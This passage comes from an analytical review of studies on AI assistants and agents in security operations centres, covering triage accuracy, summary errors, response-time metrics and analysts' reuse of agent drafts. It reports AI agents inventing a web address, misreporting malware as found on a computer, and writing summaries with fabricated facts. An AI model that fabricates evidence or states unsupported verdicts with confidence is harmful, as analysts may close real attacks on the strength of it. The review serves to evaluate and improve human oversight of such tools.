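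Ignoring the time it takes, the review with visible verdicts is worthwhile if a missed attack is at least nine times as harmful as a false alarm. At the trial's ratio of four to one, closing the emails is better. The ratio could be far higher for a finance department that pays large invoices by email.

The policy compares less favourably with a SOC that has no agent. Analysts also wrongly dismiss about 12 of the 96 flagged attacks, so closing the alerts with benign verdicts leaves about 36 attacks missed in total. The control group's recall implies about 25 missed attacks after 39 hours of work. The policy saves about 33 hours but misses roughly ten more attacks. It could still improve security if analysts used those hours to find more than ten equally serious attacks elsewhere.

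Bono considers only two options, reviewing everything with the verdict visible or reviewing nothing. If seeing the verdict makes analysts less careful, a SOC could hide it. The bottom row of the table shows the possible effect, assuming analysts who can't see the verdict would perform like the control group. Reviews with the verdict hidden would catch seven more attacks than reviews with it visible, but would take nine more hours and add 180 false alarms. A SOC could also limit reviews to emails sent to people who can approve payments, or check a random sample of closed emails to estimate how many attacks the agent misses.

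The question now extends beyond email because, according to Microsoft's product documentation, the same agent, renamed the Security Alert Triage Agent, also handles some alerts about cloud systems and user accounts. It closes alerts that it judges to be false alarms and leaves the others for an analyst. It is generally available for reported emails and in preview for the new alert types. One of these covers suspicious inbox rules linked to payment fraud, much like the rule in the Leeds incident.

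The phishing trial provides little evidence of how well the policy would work for those alerts. If the agent wrongly closed the Leeds alert, the attacker would already be inside the mailbox and could go on reading invoices. Analysts can inspect the agent's reasoning and change its classification, but their corrections can teach it only about email alerts. The performance page shows the agent's daily activity, average triage time and use of computing capacity, none of which would reveal a missed attack.

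### The cost of fact-checking incident summaries

The phishing trial used planted errors in a yes-or-no task. Kramer and colleagues examined errors that a language model made on its own when summarising 50 incidents at Google. The incidents, ten each of five types, dated from 2022 and 2023, before language models were likely to have influenced the original summaries. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote new summaries from the investigation notes. It was a small model even in 2024, when the study took place, so its error rates should not be taken as current.

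Fifteen of the 18 analysts compared the AI summaries with the originals, without knowing which was which. They preferred the original in 61% of 211 comparisons. They mentioned factual errors in the AI summary in 42% of comparisons and in the original in 4%. They mentioned missing details in the AI summary in 35%.

Some of the errors could have changed how a reader understood the incident. One summary implied that security software had blocked malware before it ran, when the first stage had already run. Another stated that a project's owner was improving security, which was not in the notes. Missing details were most common in malware cases, at 62%. The instructions to write only two or three sentences and avoid technical words probably contributed.

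These percentages come from the reasons analysts gave for their preferences, so they leave out any error that nobody noticed or that did not affect the choice. Several analysts could also report the same error, since each summary appeared in about four comparisons.

The analysts then wrote 142 summaries, 75 of them by editing an AI draft and the rest from scratch. Editing took an average of 250 seconds and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could be due to chance. Analysts corrected at least one factual error in 59% of the drafts. They found editing easier than writing from scratch for 48% of the drafts, and harder for 17%.

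Fact-checking can use up much of the time that a draft saves. An analyst can confirm a true statement by finding one supporting entry in the notes, but may have to read all of them to be sure that the invented claim about the project's owner is not there. One participant reported that the drafts worked very well when every fact was right, but that when the model had made things up, editing took longer than starting afresh.

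The earlier inequality gives a rough estimate of the time spent checking and editing drafts. Suppose that analysts threw away the 17% of drafts they found harder to edit and wrote those summaries from scratch in 310 seconds. For the average to be 250 seconds, checking and editing a draft must take about 196 seconds, or 63% of the time needed to write one. The drafts would then stop saving time if analysts threw away more than about 37% of them.

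Checking a draft would probably be faster in a real incident. Participants first had to learn the details of an old case, which took time with or without a draft. An analyst who had just investigated the incident would recognise many errors immediately, but might also read the draft less carefully after a long investigation.

Two analysts who had not taken part in the earlier stages compared the edited summaries with the originals. They preferred the edited version in 77% of 150 comparisons, the original in 11%, and found the two equally good in the rest. This suggests that a person can turn a flawed draft into a good summary, but the comparison favoured the edited summaries because participants had been told what a good summary should contain, while the originals came from analysts doing their normal work, possibly under pressure. A fairer comparison would have used the summaries that participants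 wrote from scratch under the same conditions.

The edited summaries were also about 30% longer than the originals, which may have made them look more complete. Kramer and colleagues did not check how many factual errors remained after editing. Analysts changed less than 1% of the text in about a quarter of the drafts, perhaps because those drafts were already good or because the analysts missed errors in them.

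Writing a summary can also be a form of validation. One participant valued it as a chance to pause and check whether the investigation had answered the original questions and whether everything fitted together. An analyst who only edits a draft may skip this check. In the Leeds incident, having to explain how the attacker got in could lead an analyst to notice that nobody had checked for a newly registered phone.

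### Evidence from non-experts and students

Some smaller experiments cover other tasks, mostly with participants who were not professional analysts. They can suggest how people come to accept wrong advice, but they are too small to show how often analysts do so.

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, asked 34 people to identify phishing emails and 24 to identify network intrusions. The second group had studied or researched cybersecurity but had no practical experience of the task. Participants could question an assistant on half of their cases. The assistant ran on Llama 2 for the emails and GPT-4 for the intrusions, both now old models.

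| | Phishing, alone | Phishing, with assistant | Intrusions, alone | Intrusions, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 73% | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Recall | 91% | 94% | 59% | 75% |

The rise in recall from 59% to 75% is promising but uncertain. Each person judged only three emails, or two network samples, under each condition. In the intrusion task, everyone worked alone first, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

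In each task, participants corrected 14 wrong answers after good advice from the assistant. They kept a wrong answer despite good advice in eight phishing cases and six intrusion cases, and changed a right answer to a wrong one in three phishing cases and five intrusion cases. These participants therefore ignored good advice slightly more often than they accepted bad advice. The assistant gave good advice much more often, which gave them more chances to ignore it, so the difference does not mean that they were too sceptical.

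In the phishing task, confident wording raised the odds that people followed the assistant nearly fivefold compared with tentative wording. This is a problem when a model sounds certain without good reason. An analyst might close a case after reading "this is a legitimate email" but leave it open after reading "I found no suspicious links", even if both answers rested on the same search.

*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) compared two focus groups of master's students with some cybersecurity training. Eleven students worked without AI, and ten could use any language model they liked. Both groups answered questions on six topics, including phishing, suspicious sign-ins and defences against different attacks.

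The students with AI did better on most of the easier questions. The gap was largest for a legitimate message, which 88% of the students with AI recognised as safe, compared with 18% of those without it. On one of the hardest questions, several students with AI chose the wrong defence. They also tended to recommend redundancy, such as keeping spare systems, against attacks that it does little to stop.

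The study can't show that AI caused these mistakes, because the students used different models and Pekaric and colleagues did not test the models alone. Still, if several people ask similar models and make the same mistake, a SOC should be cautious about treating a colleague's agreement as independent confirmation.

Pekaric and colleagues also found that students who scored higher on a questionnaire about recovering from stress performed better, especially with AI. The correlation in the AI group was very high (0.92), but it comes from ten people whose scores mostly differed by only a point or two on a 24-point range, so it would be a poor basis for choosing which analysts should use an assistant.

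Early experience with an assistant may also affect how closely people check its later advice. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people sort simulated alerts with an assistant that sometimes gave misleading recommendations. They report that people who saw correct advice early often began to accept it almost automatically, while people who saw early errors kept checking and overruling the assistant even after it improved.

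This agrees with the earlier research on first impressions, but the study adds little support for it. The description of the participants omits how many there were and how many were SOC analysts. Malamas and Koutras also state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how some people could have met the errors earlier than others. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to randomise the position of the errors, as Beck and colleagues did.

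People can also distrust advice simply because it comes from AI. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 57 master's students each read eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. The researchers attributed the final recommendation to either a human expert or an AI. Students disagreed with the recommendation more often when they thought it came from an AI. Those with more security expertise were more likely to agree with the recommendations.

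## Response times and reopened incidents in live operations

Records from working SOCs cover months of real incidents, including the queues and interruptions that the trials left out. But nobody assigned the assistant at random, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it.

### Difference-in-differences

Bono and colleagues studied Security Copilot this way in 2024, using 95,522 incidents from 89 organisations that adopted it and 88 similar ones for comparison. Before adoption, the MTTR was 58 minutes among the adopters and 53 minutes in the comparison group. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed:

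effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose the adopters' average later falls from 58 minutes to 44 while the comparison group's rises from 53 to 56, perhaps because attacks everywhere have become harder to investigate. (The 44 and 56 are invented.) The adopters' average has fallen by 14 minutes. Comparing the two groups only afterwards gives a saving of 12 minutes, but ignores the adopters' slower start. Difference-in-differences gives (44 − 58) − (56 − 53) = −17 minutes, a saving of 29% of the adopters' original average.

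The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Copilot. Matching makes this more plausible by selecting comparison organisations that resemble the adopters in the available records, but it can't remove differences that the records leave out. For example, an organisation may hire experienced analysts in the same quarter that it buys Copilot. If it bought Copilot after an unusually bad few months, its times would probably have improved anyway. Bono and colleagues warn that adopters may differ in such ways and describe their result as an association, not proof that Copilot made analysts faster.

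### How strong the evidence for a 30% reduction is

The researchers found no significant change in the first two months after adoption. In the third month, MTTR was 30% lower than the comparison group's trend would predict (p = 0.049). Thirty percent of the original 58 minutes is about 17 minutes per incident.

A delay makes sense if analysts need time to learn the tool. However, the p-value is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold, so the true reduction could plausibly be anything from almost zero to more than half. With three months tested, at least one p-value would also fall below 0.05 about 14% of the time if the tests were independent and Copilot had no effect.

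The comparison is effectively between 177 organisations, which contributed an average of about 540 incidents each. Incidents in the same SOC share analysts, tools and habits, so the large number of incidents adds less certainty than it seems to. In most of the alternative analyses the result was significant only at the weaker 10% level, and in one it was not significant, although Bono and colleagues call it robust to several modelling decisions.

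The study also covers only incidents that analysts closed within 12 hours. Such a limit stops forgotten tickets from dominating the average, but it removes many of the most serious attacks and can distort the result. For example, if nine incidents take 30 minutes each and a tenth takes 11 hours, the average is 93 minutes. If an assistant slows the tenth to 13 hours, that incident is excluded and the average falls to 30 minutes.

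*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) cites internal Microsoft measurements in which organisations see up to 232 incidents a day and never resolve 51% of them. Those unresolved incidents have no closing time. If an assistant helps analysts close simple incidents they would otherwise have left open, MTTR can fall even though no investigation has become faster.

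The reduction is still probably real, since professionals in Microsoft's randomised trial also worked 23% faster overall. The live data are too weak to establish how large it is, and they come from a 2024 product.

### Reopened incidents as a measure of decision quality

Microsoft researchers followed up in 2025 with data from 378 adopting organisations. Adoption was associated with 23% fewer alerts per incident and a 68% lower probability that a closed incident would be reopened.

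The number of alerts per incident can fall because analysts are stopping attacks sooner. If an analyst locks the criminal out of the Leeds mailbox early, the criminal can't trigger further alerts by downloading files or sending false invoices. But the number can also fall because the monitoring software groups alerts differently, or because a SOC starts to receive more small, harmless incidents.

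Reopening looks like a more direct measure of quality, because analysts may reopen a case when they discover that they closed it too soon. But the result depends heavily on how the researchers prepared the data. Without one of their filters, the reduction in reopened incidents shrinks from 68% to 19% and is no longer statistically significant.

Even a reliable fall in reopenings would be hard to interpret. An incident reopens only if someone notices the mistake, so, leaving aside cases reopened for administrative reasons,

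reopened incidents = wrongly closed incidents × share of mistakes noticed later

The following invented figures show how very different SOCs could report the same improvement.

| Situation | Wrongly closed | Noticed later | Reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Better decisions | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| Same decisions, less follow-up | 20 | 15% | 3 |
| Worse decisions, much less follow-up | 30 | 10% | 3 |

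The case in the bottom row is a realistic danger because, as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* points out, a closed alert may receive no further review. An analyst who accepts a benign verdict after a glance closes the incident sooner, and nobody reopens it unless the attacker later does something conspicuous, so both of Microsoft's measures would improve. Conversely, a SOC that starts to re-examine a sample of its closed cases will probably reopen more of them, which will make its figures look worse even though its checking has improved.

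Microsoft's marketing e-book *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense* leaves out these difficulties. It presents the 68% as "fewer mistakes", although the researchers did not measure mistakes. It also calls the 30% fall in MTTR "a sustained improvement that minimizes adversary dwell time". The fall was significant in only one month, and dwell time, the period an attacker spends inside a network, starts long before an analyst opens the incident.

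### Why closure time is not containment time

Suppose an analyst opens the Leeds incident at 09:10, ends the sessions and disables the forwarding rule at 09:25, and closes the case at 10:40 after warning suppliers and writing a report. The closure time is 90 minutes. The criminal, who signed in at 08:41, had access for 44 minutes.

If an assistant shortens report writing by 27 minutes, closure time falls by 30%, but the criminal still has 44 minutes. If the analyst instead opens the incident 15 minutes earlier and works at the same speed, the criminal has a third less time, but closure time is still 90 minutes because it is measured from when the analyst opens the incident. Faster closure can speed up containment indirectly, since an analyst who finishes one case sooner can start the next one sooner. Bono and colleagues' measure would not capture that benefit either.

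ReliaQuest, which runs security operations for other organisations, reports in its *2026 Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026) that attackers in 2025 took an average of 34 minutes to get from their first foothold to another system. The fastest took four minutes, and the quickest theft of data took six. A 30% reduction from 58 minutes would bring average closure to about 41 minutes, still longer than the average attacker needed to spread. The comparison is rough because the two times are measured from different starting points and most incidents are harmless, but a SOC could meet an ambitious closure target and still contain most intrusions too late.

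According to Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues that counting tickets or timing their closure encourages analysts to dismiss alerts as false positives instead of investigating them.

Chismon would judge a SOC by how quickly it detects and responds to attacks. Real intrusions should be rare, which makes this hard to measure. Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* explains that Chismon therefore recommends simulating them. Testers can attack in secret, which is called red teaming, or work openly with the SOC, which is called purple teaming and lets them cover more methods of attack in the same time. Because the testers know what they did and when, a SOC can measure containment directly and count the attacks that analysts wrongly closed. Running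 the same simulations with and without an assistant would show much more about its effect than a fall in MTTR does.

### Figures from operators in 2026

Security companies now report much larger reductions than Microsoft's 30%. Sophos (2026) released a year of results from its managed service, which monitors 40,000 customers. Ramsey and Chakravarty's *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (2026) describes Google's investigation agent. The Hacker News' *One missed threat per week* (2026) covers 25 million alerts that the security company Intezer processed with its own AI. ReliaQuest's *Threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* (2026) compares automated with manual containment.

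| Source | Reported speed | Other reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos | 89 seconds from the creation of a case to an automated response | AI closed 52% of cases without a person |
| Ramsey and Chakravarty | 60 seconds, against a "typical" 30 minutes by hand | More than 5 million alerts investigated |
| The Hacker News | Median triage of less than a minute | 98% of verdicts correct, under 2% of alerts escalated |
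| ReliaQuest | Containment within 4 minutes, against up to 16 hours by hand | None for accuracy |

Sophos's figure is one of the more useful because it measures the time from the creation of a case to a response, including any time in the queue. It covers only cases that the AI is allowed to resolve, which are probably the simpler ones. Sophos does not give an earlier figure for the same kind of case, or say what share of the 52% the AI closed wrongly.

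The comparisons with manual work are weaker. ReliaQuest compares a fast automated response with the slowest manual ones, which would favour almost any tool. Google's 30 minutes is a general estimate, and estimates vary widely. Respondents to a survey by the vendor Prophet Security put the average investigation at about 75 minutes.

A system with 98% accuracy could still give 500,000 wrong verdicts on 25 million alerts. Because so few alerts are malicious, it could also miss most attacks and still be 98% accurate. A buyer would need to know the system's recall and who decided which verdicts were correct.

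These companies show that software can investigate an alert in about a minute. Their figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how much sooner an organisation using the software contains attacks, or how many more attacks it misses.

IBM's annual survey of data breaches compares organisations by their use of security AI and automation. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that organisations using these tools had breach lifecycles 65 days shorter. The average lifecycle was 247 days, which SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) divides into 183 days to identify a breach and 64 to contain it. The 65-day gap is slightly longer than the average containment period, so faster response is unlikely to explain all of it. Better detection may have contributed, or organisations that buy these tools may also have more staff and better logs.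 Security AI and automation also includes far more than assistants for analysts, and all 602 organisations surveyed had suffered a breach, so the survey leaves out any that stopped their attacks in time.

### Attacks that the original alerts missed

Freitas and Gharib come closer to measuring the malicious activity that can go unnoticed in a closed case. They describe a Microsoft agent that searches for malicious activity not covered by an incident's existing alerts. The agent collects related events, proposes explanations, including harmless ones, and looks for evidence for and against each. If it finds a missing part of the attack, it raises a new alert.

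Over 120 days, the agent raised alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated. Customers graded 1,088 of these alerts and judged 80.1% correct. If the graded alerts are representative, roughly 12% of the incidents contained real malicious activity that the original alerts had missed. In a separate review of 1,764 alerts, Microsoft's experts judged that 83.7% recovered a missing stage of the attack.

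The 12% figure suggests that an analyst who resolves every alert in an incident can still leave part of the attack in place, like the second phone in the Leeds example. Such an incident would close quickly and might never reopen. The figure is not an error rate for analysts, who may have found some of the activity themselves. The agent also concentrates on high-priority incidents, where missing activity is probably more common.

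The agent's checks also miss some attack activity. Freitas and Gharib took ten complex incidents, removed all the alerts for one phase of the attack at a time, and tested whether the agent could find the missing activity in the raw records. When the agent used the newer model GPT-5.4, 97% of its alerts were correct, but it found only 66% of the missing activity.

Nearly 1% of confirmed incidents in Intezer's records began as alerts marked low-severity or informational, according to its *Alert fatigue is costing you* (2026). A SOC that automatically closed all such alerts without investigation would improve its average response time but miss those attacks. Intezer has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a product that investigates every alert. The count also depends on how well its own system recognises attacks.

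### Surveys and customer testimonials

The weakest figures come from people's own estimates. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), users of AI estimated that it had cut investigation time by about a third. This is close to Microsoft's 30%, but the agreement means little because the estimate comes from about 100 people (40% of the 250 respondents had deployed AI), and participants in Microsoft's trials often overestimated how much time Copilot had saved them.

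Customer stories are harder still to interpret. Microsoft's product page lists the 30% reduction under "Measured impact" but omits its uncertainty, and also quotes customers. According to the page, the inspection company TÜV SÜD analyses threats 60–70% faster with Copilot, and the animal-health company Elanco cut response times by up to 50%. Elanco also used a Microsoft service staffed by human experts, so its result can't be credited to Copilot alone. Forrester, a consultancy, based its account of Copilot's benefits on two interviews, one of which was the source of its figure of a 50% reduction in the risk of a security incident. Such stories can show where customers find a tool useful, but companies choose which ones to publish.

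Microsoft has had an opportunity to produce better evidence. In November 2025, it announced that it would add Security Copilot to a common business subscription, Microsoft 365 E5, and activate it for customers in phases. If the order of activation was unrelated to how well each SOC worked, researchers could compare customers who received it early with those still waiting. They would have to include every customer with access, whether or not they used it, because customers who choose to use it may differ from those who don't.

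## Field studies of analysts working with assistants

Some researchers have directly studied what analysts do with an assistant's advice, which closure times and reopened cases don't show. They have read the questions analysts asked a language model, compared an assistant's drafts with the reports analysts filed, or taken jobs in a SOC.

### What analysts ask a language model

The largest collection of analysts' queries comes from eSentire, a company that monitors security for other organisations. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months, from May 2023 to March 2024. The study was a collaboration with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The analysts volunteered and could use the model as they liked. One sent about 600 queries, while 34 used it only lightly.

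In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked about commands, typically what a line of code from a log does. In another 22%, they asked for help with writing, such as correcting the grammar of an incident description, and 11% were about scripts and other code.

Most conversations were short. The analyst asked only one question in 41% of all conversations. Of the 532 longer conversations, 57% had two questions and 18% had three. A typical two-question conversation lasted two minutes from the first message to the last.

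Only about 4% of queries asked for a decision, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts preferred to interpret the evidence and decide for themselves, and CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* presents the figure the same way. However, the trial's design may partly explain the low figure. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and company policy prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data. Analysts therefore had little reason to ask for a verdict on an account whose records the model could not access.

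Analysts also received judgements they had not asked for. When they asked what a command did, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour, described the risks and recommended further steps. The 4% therefore measures how analysts worded their questions, and the model may have influenced many more decisions.

The figure also varied by subject. Singh and colleagues classified 13 of the 61 queries about email security as threat assessments of mail rules. The text of a rule like the one in the Leeds incident may contain enough evidence to make it worth asking for a verdict.

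### Why query logs show use but not correctness

If an analyst asks what a command does, receives a wrong explanation and dismisses a real attack, the log contains one short exchange that looks successful. If the analyst notices the mistake and asks again, the log contains a longer exchange that looks less efficient, even though the outcome is better.

To measure correctness, researchers would need to know the right answer, what the analyst concluded and what happened afterwards. Singh and colleagues had no data on the speed or accuracy of investigations. They also did not grade the model's answers, partly because eSentire had removed identifying details that a grader would need to understand each case.

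Analysts' use of the model grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024, which suggests that some found it worth returning to. But two analysts kept using it for months despite apparent errors, while another stopped after two wrong answers in a row. The researchers classified only one query as fact-checking, but analysts may have checked answers in other programs, which the log did not cover.

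CSIRO planned to extend the study to two years of use. According to Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4*, the extension would add analysts' own accounts and use log data to measure outcomes.

### An assistant built inside a university SOC

Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, could trace an assistant's advice further, into the reports analysts filed. Two doctoral students from the University of South Florida worked as tier-1 analysts in a university SOC during 14 months of fieldwork. They saw that analysts spent much of each shift copying details between programs, so they built an agent to collect evidence and draft reports. Other analysts could use the agent during the last four months.

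*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, an earlier paper on the same project by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, includes an example of how the agent works. The example involves an alert that a campus computer had contacted a server that criminals might be using to control infected machines.

1. The agent found the connection in the network logs.
2. It looked up the server on VirusTotal, a website that combines the results of many security scanners. Of 95 scanners, 17 flagged the domain name, but none flagged the numerical address.
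3. It searched other logs for the computer's internal address, then found which device had been using that address at the time.
4. It looked up the device's owner and wrote a report, which concluded that the computer was probably infected and recommended isolating it.

All the agent's tools were read-only, so it could not lock an account or disconnect a computer. The models ran on the SOC's own hardware, which kept names and internal addresses inside the university.

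The main study covers 108 tickets from the end of April to the end of July 2026. Each ticket is the record of an alert that an analyst had to close. Six analysts used the agent, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets. Managers chose analysts with at least six months' experience to reduce the risk of missed errors, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

### What analysts kept and what they changed

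Banstola and colleagues compared the words in each draft with those in the filed report. Even a report that an analyst wrote independently scored about 50%, because it mentioned the same addresses and devices. The median score was 96.7%. Of the 108 reports, 59 scored at least 95% and 28 below 75%.

Analysts used 35 drafts almost word for word, used parts of 63 and discarded the text of 10, so 98 reports (91%) kept some of the agent's content. The scores cluster near the top, which partly supports the researchers' conclusion that analysts either took a draft nearly whole or wrote their own report from scratch. However, analysts kept some of the draft's text in 21 of the 28 low-scoring reports, so most of those were not written from scratch.

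Analysts kept the agent's verdict in 72 tickets (67%) and its recommendation in 74 (69%), less often than they kept its text. The most common edit was to keep almost everything but delete the recommended action.

The 69% overstates the recommendations' success because it includes 38 tickets in which the agent had judged the alert benign, so there was no action to delete. In the other 70, analysts kept the recommendation 36 times, or about half. Two of the recommendations they deleted were sound but no longer necessary, because someone had already disabled the user's account or blocked the traffic.

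The next table shows how the verdicts changed.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to something less serious. They accepted all 38 benign verdicts, which may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless. But wrong benign verdicts misled people most in Bono's phishing trial, and these records are not enough to determine whether the same happened here.

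Banstola and colleagues suggest that their observations ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much. In the table, analysts often disagreed with the agent when it raised an alarm, which supports this view, but there is no similar support for alerts that the agent dismissed.

### How local knowledge settled uncertain cases

Analysts closed 26 of the 40 uncertain alerts as benign, and 15 of these came from the same detection rule. The rule detects Cloudflare tunnels, which make a computer on a private network reachable from the internet. An intruder can use one to control an infected machine, but students also set them up for their own projects. The agent could detect a tunnel but had no record of how common tunnels were on that campus, which the analysts knew from experience.

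In all 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the agent's stated uncertainty before filing the report. This may have been reasonable, but a later reader could not tell whether the analyst had contacted the student, relied on experience or wanted to close the ticket. One sentence giving the reason would have let others review the decision.

Experience can also lead analysts to miss a rare attack. The sample alert in the paper warns that a known group of attackers uses these tunnels, so "uncertain" would be an accurate verdict on each alert until someone asked the computer's owner.

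Analysts could also pass their knowledge on to the agent. One told it that nothing ending in the university's domain was malicious. This would prevent many false alarms, but it would also lead the agent to clear a university server that an attacker had taken over. A rule given in a message affects a single ticket, but analysts could also edit the agent's standing instructions, where the same rule would affect every later investigation.

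### The clear error among seven disagreements

In seven tickets, the agent's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the agent. In that ticket, a Windows computer had contacted a website that shows visitors their IP address. The site is harmless, but the connection triggered an alert because some password-stealing malware uses such sites. For background, the alert linked to a VirusTotal page about one example of this malware.

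The agent treated background information as evidence and reported the malware as though someone had found it on the computer, even though it had written in its own draft that the computer's records showed no matching activity. An analyst could have caught the mistake by asking which record connected the malware to the computer.

The researchers regard the other six cases as matters of judgement. Five depended on how much weight to give an external address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a rule for malicious activity. In four of these, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the analysts closed the tickets as benign, but the agent called the attempts malicious. This disagreement is partly about definitions, like the one over whether to count failed attacks when calculating a base rate.

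Another mistake did not show up in the verdicts. In a ticket about a Cloudflare tunnel, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The invented address looked real because it followed the usual pattern for such tunnels. The analyst discovered the mistake by asking where the address had come from.

In an earlier test by Banstola and colleagues, a similar question led the agent to correct its verdict. An alert reported a possible attack on a university web server because a request contained the word "reverse". The agent found that security scanners had flagged the sender, called the alert malicious and recommended isolating the server. When the analyst told it to examine the actual traffic, which it had not done properly, it found a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its filename and changed its verdict to a likely false alarm.

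### Why analysts accepted captured pages but not correct text

At first, the agent reported its search results as text. The text was correct, but analysts were reluctant to use it, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. They could not tell a real result from an invented one without running the search themselves, which removed much of the reason for using an assistant.

Banstola and colleagues then added software that opened the web page behind each search and took a screenshot. Analysts already attached such screenshots to their own reports. The model could write only text, so it could not have invented the image. An analyst could read the original result in a few seconds and attach the screenshot to the ticket.

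Analysts' use of the agent rose soon after the change, from three tickets in more than four weeks to 105 in the following nine weeks. The median reuse score rose from 50% to 96.7%, but the earlier figure means little because it comes from only three tickets, and the analyst used one of those drafts almost whole.

The increase in use is better evidence, though the screenshots may not explain all of it. Analysts were also becoming familiar with the agent and writing their own instructions for it. The SOC's reports normally included screenshots, so the new feature saved analysts the work of making them. That would have made the agent more attractive even if they trusted it no more than before. Analysts' comments to the researchers support the trust explanation, but the study cannot separate the effect of trust from that of convenience.

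A screenshot shows that a search took place and what the page contained. In the campus example, an analyst could see from it that 17 of 95 scanners had flagged the domain and decide whether that justified the agent calling it a "confirmed" control server. A screenshot does not show whether the search was relevant. In the password-stealing malware case, a screenshot of the VirusTotal page would have been genuine but would have contained no information about the computer. A screenshot also cannot show that the agent failed to make a search.

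People may also trust visible evidence without reading it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because they found problems or were already more sceptical. In a SOC, screenshots could therefore make advice easier to check, but also make wrong advice more convincing to analysts who don't examine them.

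### Good drafts or weak checking

High reuse could mean that the drafts were good or that analysts did not check them carefully. Let p again be the chance that a draft is wrong and c the chance that the analyst catches the error. If analysts accept every correct draft, the share they accept is

accepted = 1 − p × c

If 10% of drafts are wrong and analysts catch 90% of the errors, they accept 91% of drafts, the same share as if 30% were wrong and they caught only 30% of the errors. But wrong drafts would get through in 1% of tickets in the first case and 21% in the second.

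The records contain some signs that analysts worked carefully. In 51 tickets, analysts added a screenshot that the agent had not captured, so they had probably done some searching themselves. In 12, they filled in a device, user or other detail that the agent had failed to find. However, a missing stage of an attack may not leave an obvious gap in a report the way a missing name does.

Other signs are less reassuring. In 91 of the 108 tickets, the analyst sent the agent nothing after the opening request. Near the end of the study, one of the heaviest users told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This could reflect well-earned trust, but the analyst may also have been getting less practice at investigating alone.

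Reuse depends on presentation as well as quality. The median reuse score for drafts was 69.8% with the original instructions, 94.2% with revised instructions that changed only the report's layout, and 98.2% with analysts' own instructions. Tickets were not randomly assigned to these versions, so the differences may have other causes. Still, changing the layout cannot make an investigation more accurate, and analysts need to edit a report less when it is in their preferred format, whether or not its verdict is right.

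Reuse also depends on whether staff request the drafts or software generates them automatically. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system whose staff used only 19.4% of AI-written replies to patients. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no answer. The analysts in Florida requested drafts only for tickets they had chosen, so their reuse rate would probably fall if a SOC generated a draft for every alert.

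People who edit a draft can still leave some of its mistakes in place. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) examined beginners who edited AI-written descriptions of videos. One added an action the draft had missed but kept the draft's phrase "the woman" for the main character instead of using her name. An analyst might similarly add a missing sign-in record to a draft but keep its wrong account of how the attack began. The reuse score would fall even though the main error remained.

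Researchers can plant errors in AI drafts to tell whether people accept them because the drafts are good or because checking is weak. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 doctors handled 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical information service, doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty replies unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Measured only by reuse or satisfaction, these results could have looked like a success.

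Professionals can still remove many errors by checking. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot. Doctors who have just seen a patient can check the note against their memory of the appointment, whereas an analyst knows an attack only through the collected evidence.

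A SOC could run a similar experiment with old tickets, so that a planted error would not endanger a live investigation. It could also ask independent analysts to investigate a sample of closed tickets without seeing the drafts, as Banstola and colleagues suggest as a next step. The sample would have to be large, because even if all 38 benign verdicts proved correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 8%.

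Logs of what analysts opened would also help. If an analyst files a report seconds after the draft appears, without opening any of the evidence, they probably didn't check it carefully. A long delay is harder to interpret, because the analyst may have been investigating, handling another alert or taking a break.

### How much time the assistant saved

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent cut the time its three main users spent on a ticket by 30% to 50%. They measured how long tickets took with the agent, but for manual work they had only the analysts' estimates from interviews.

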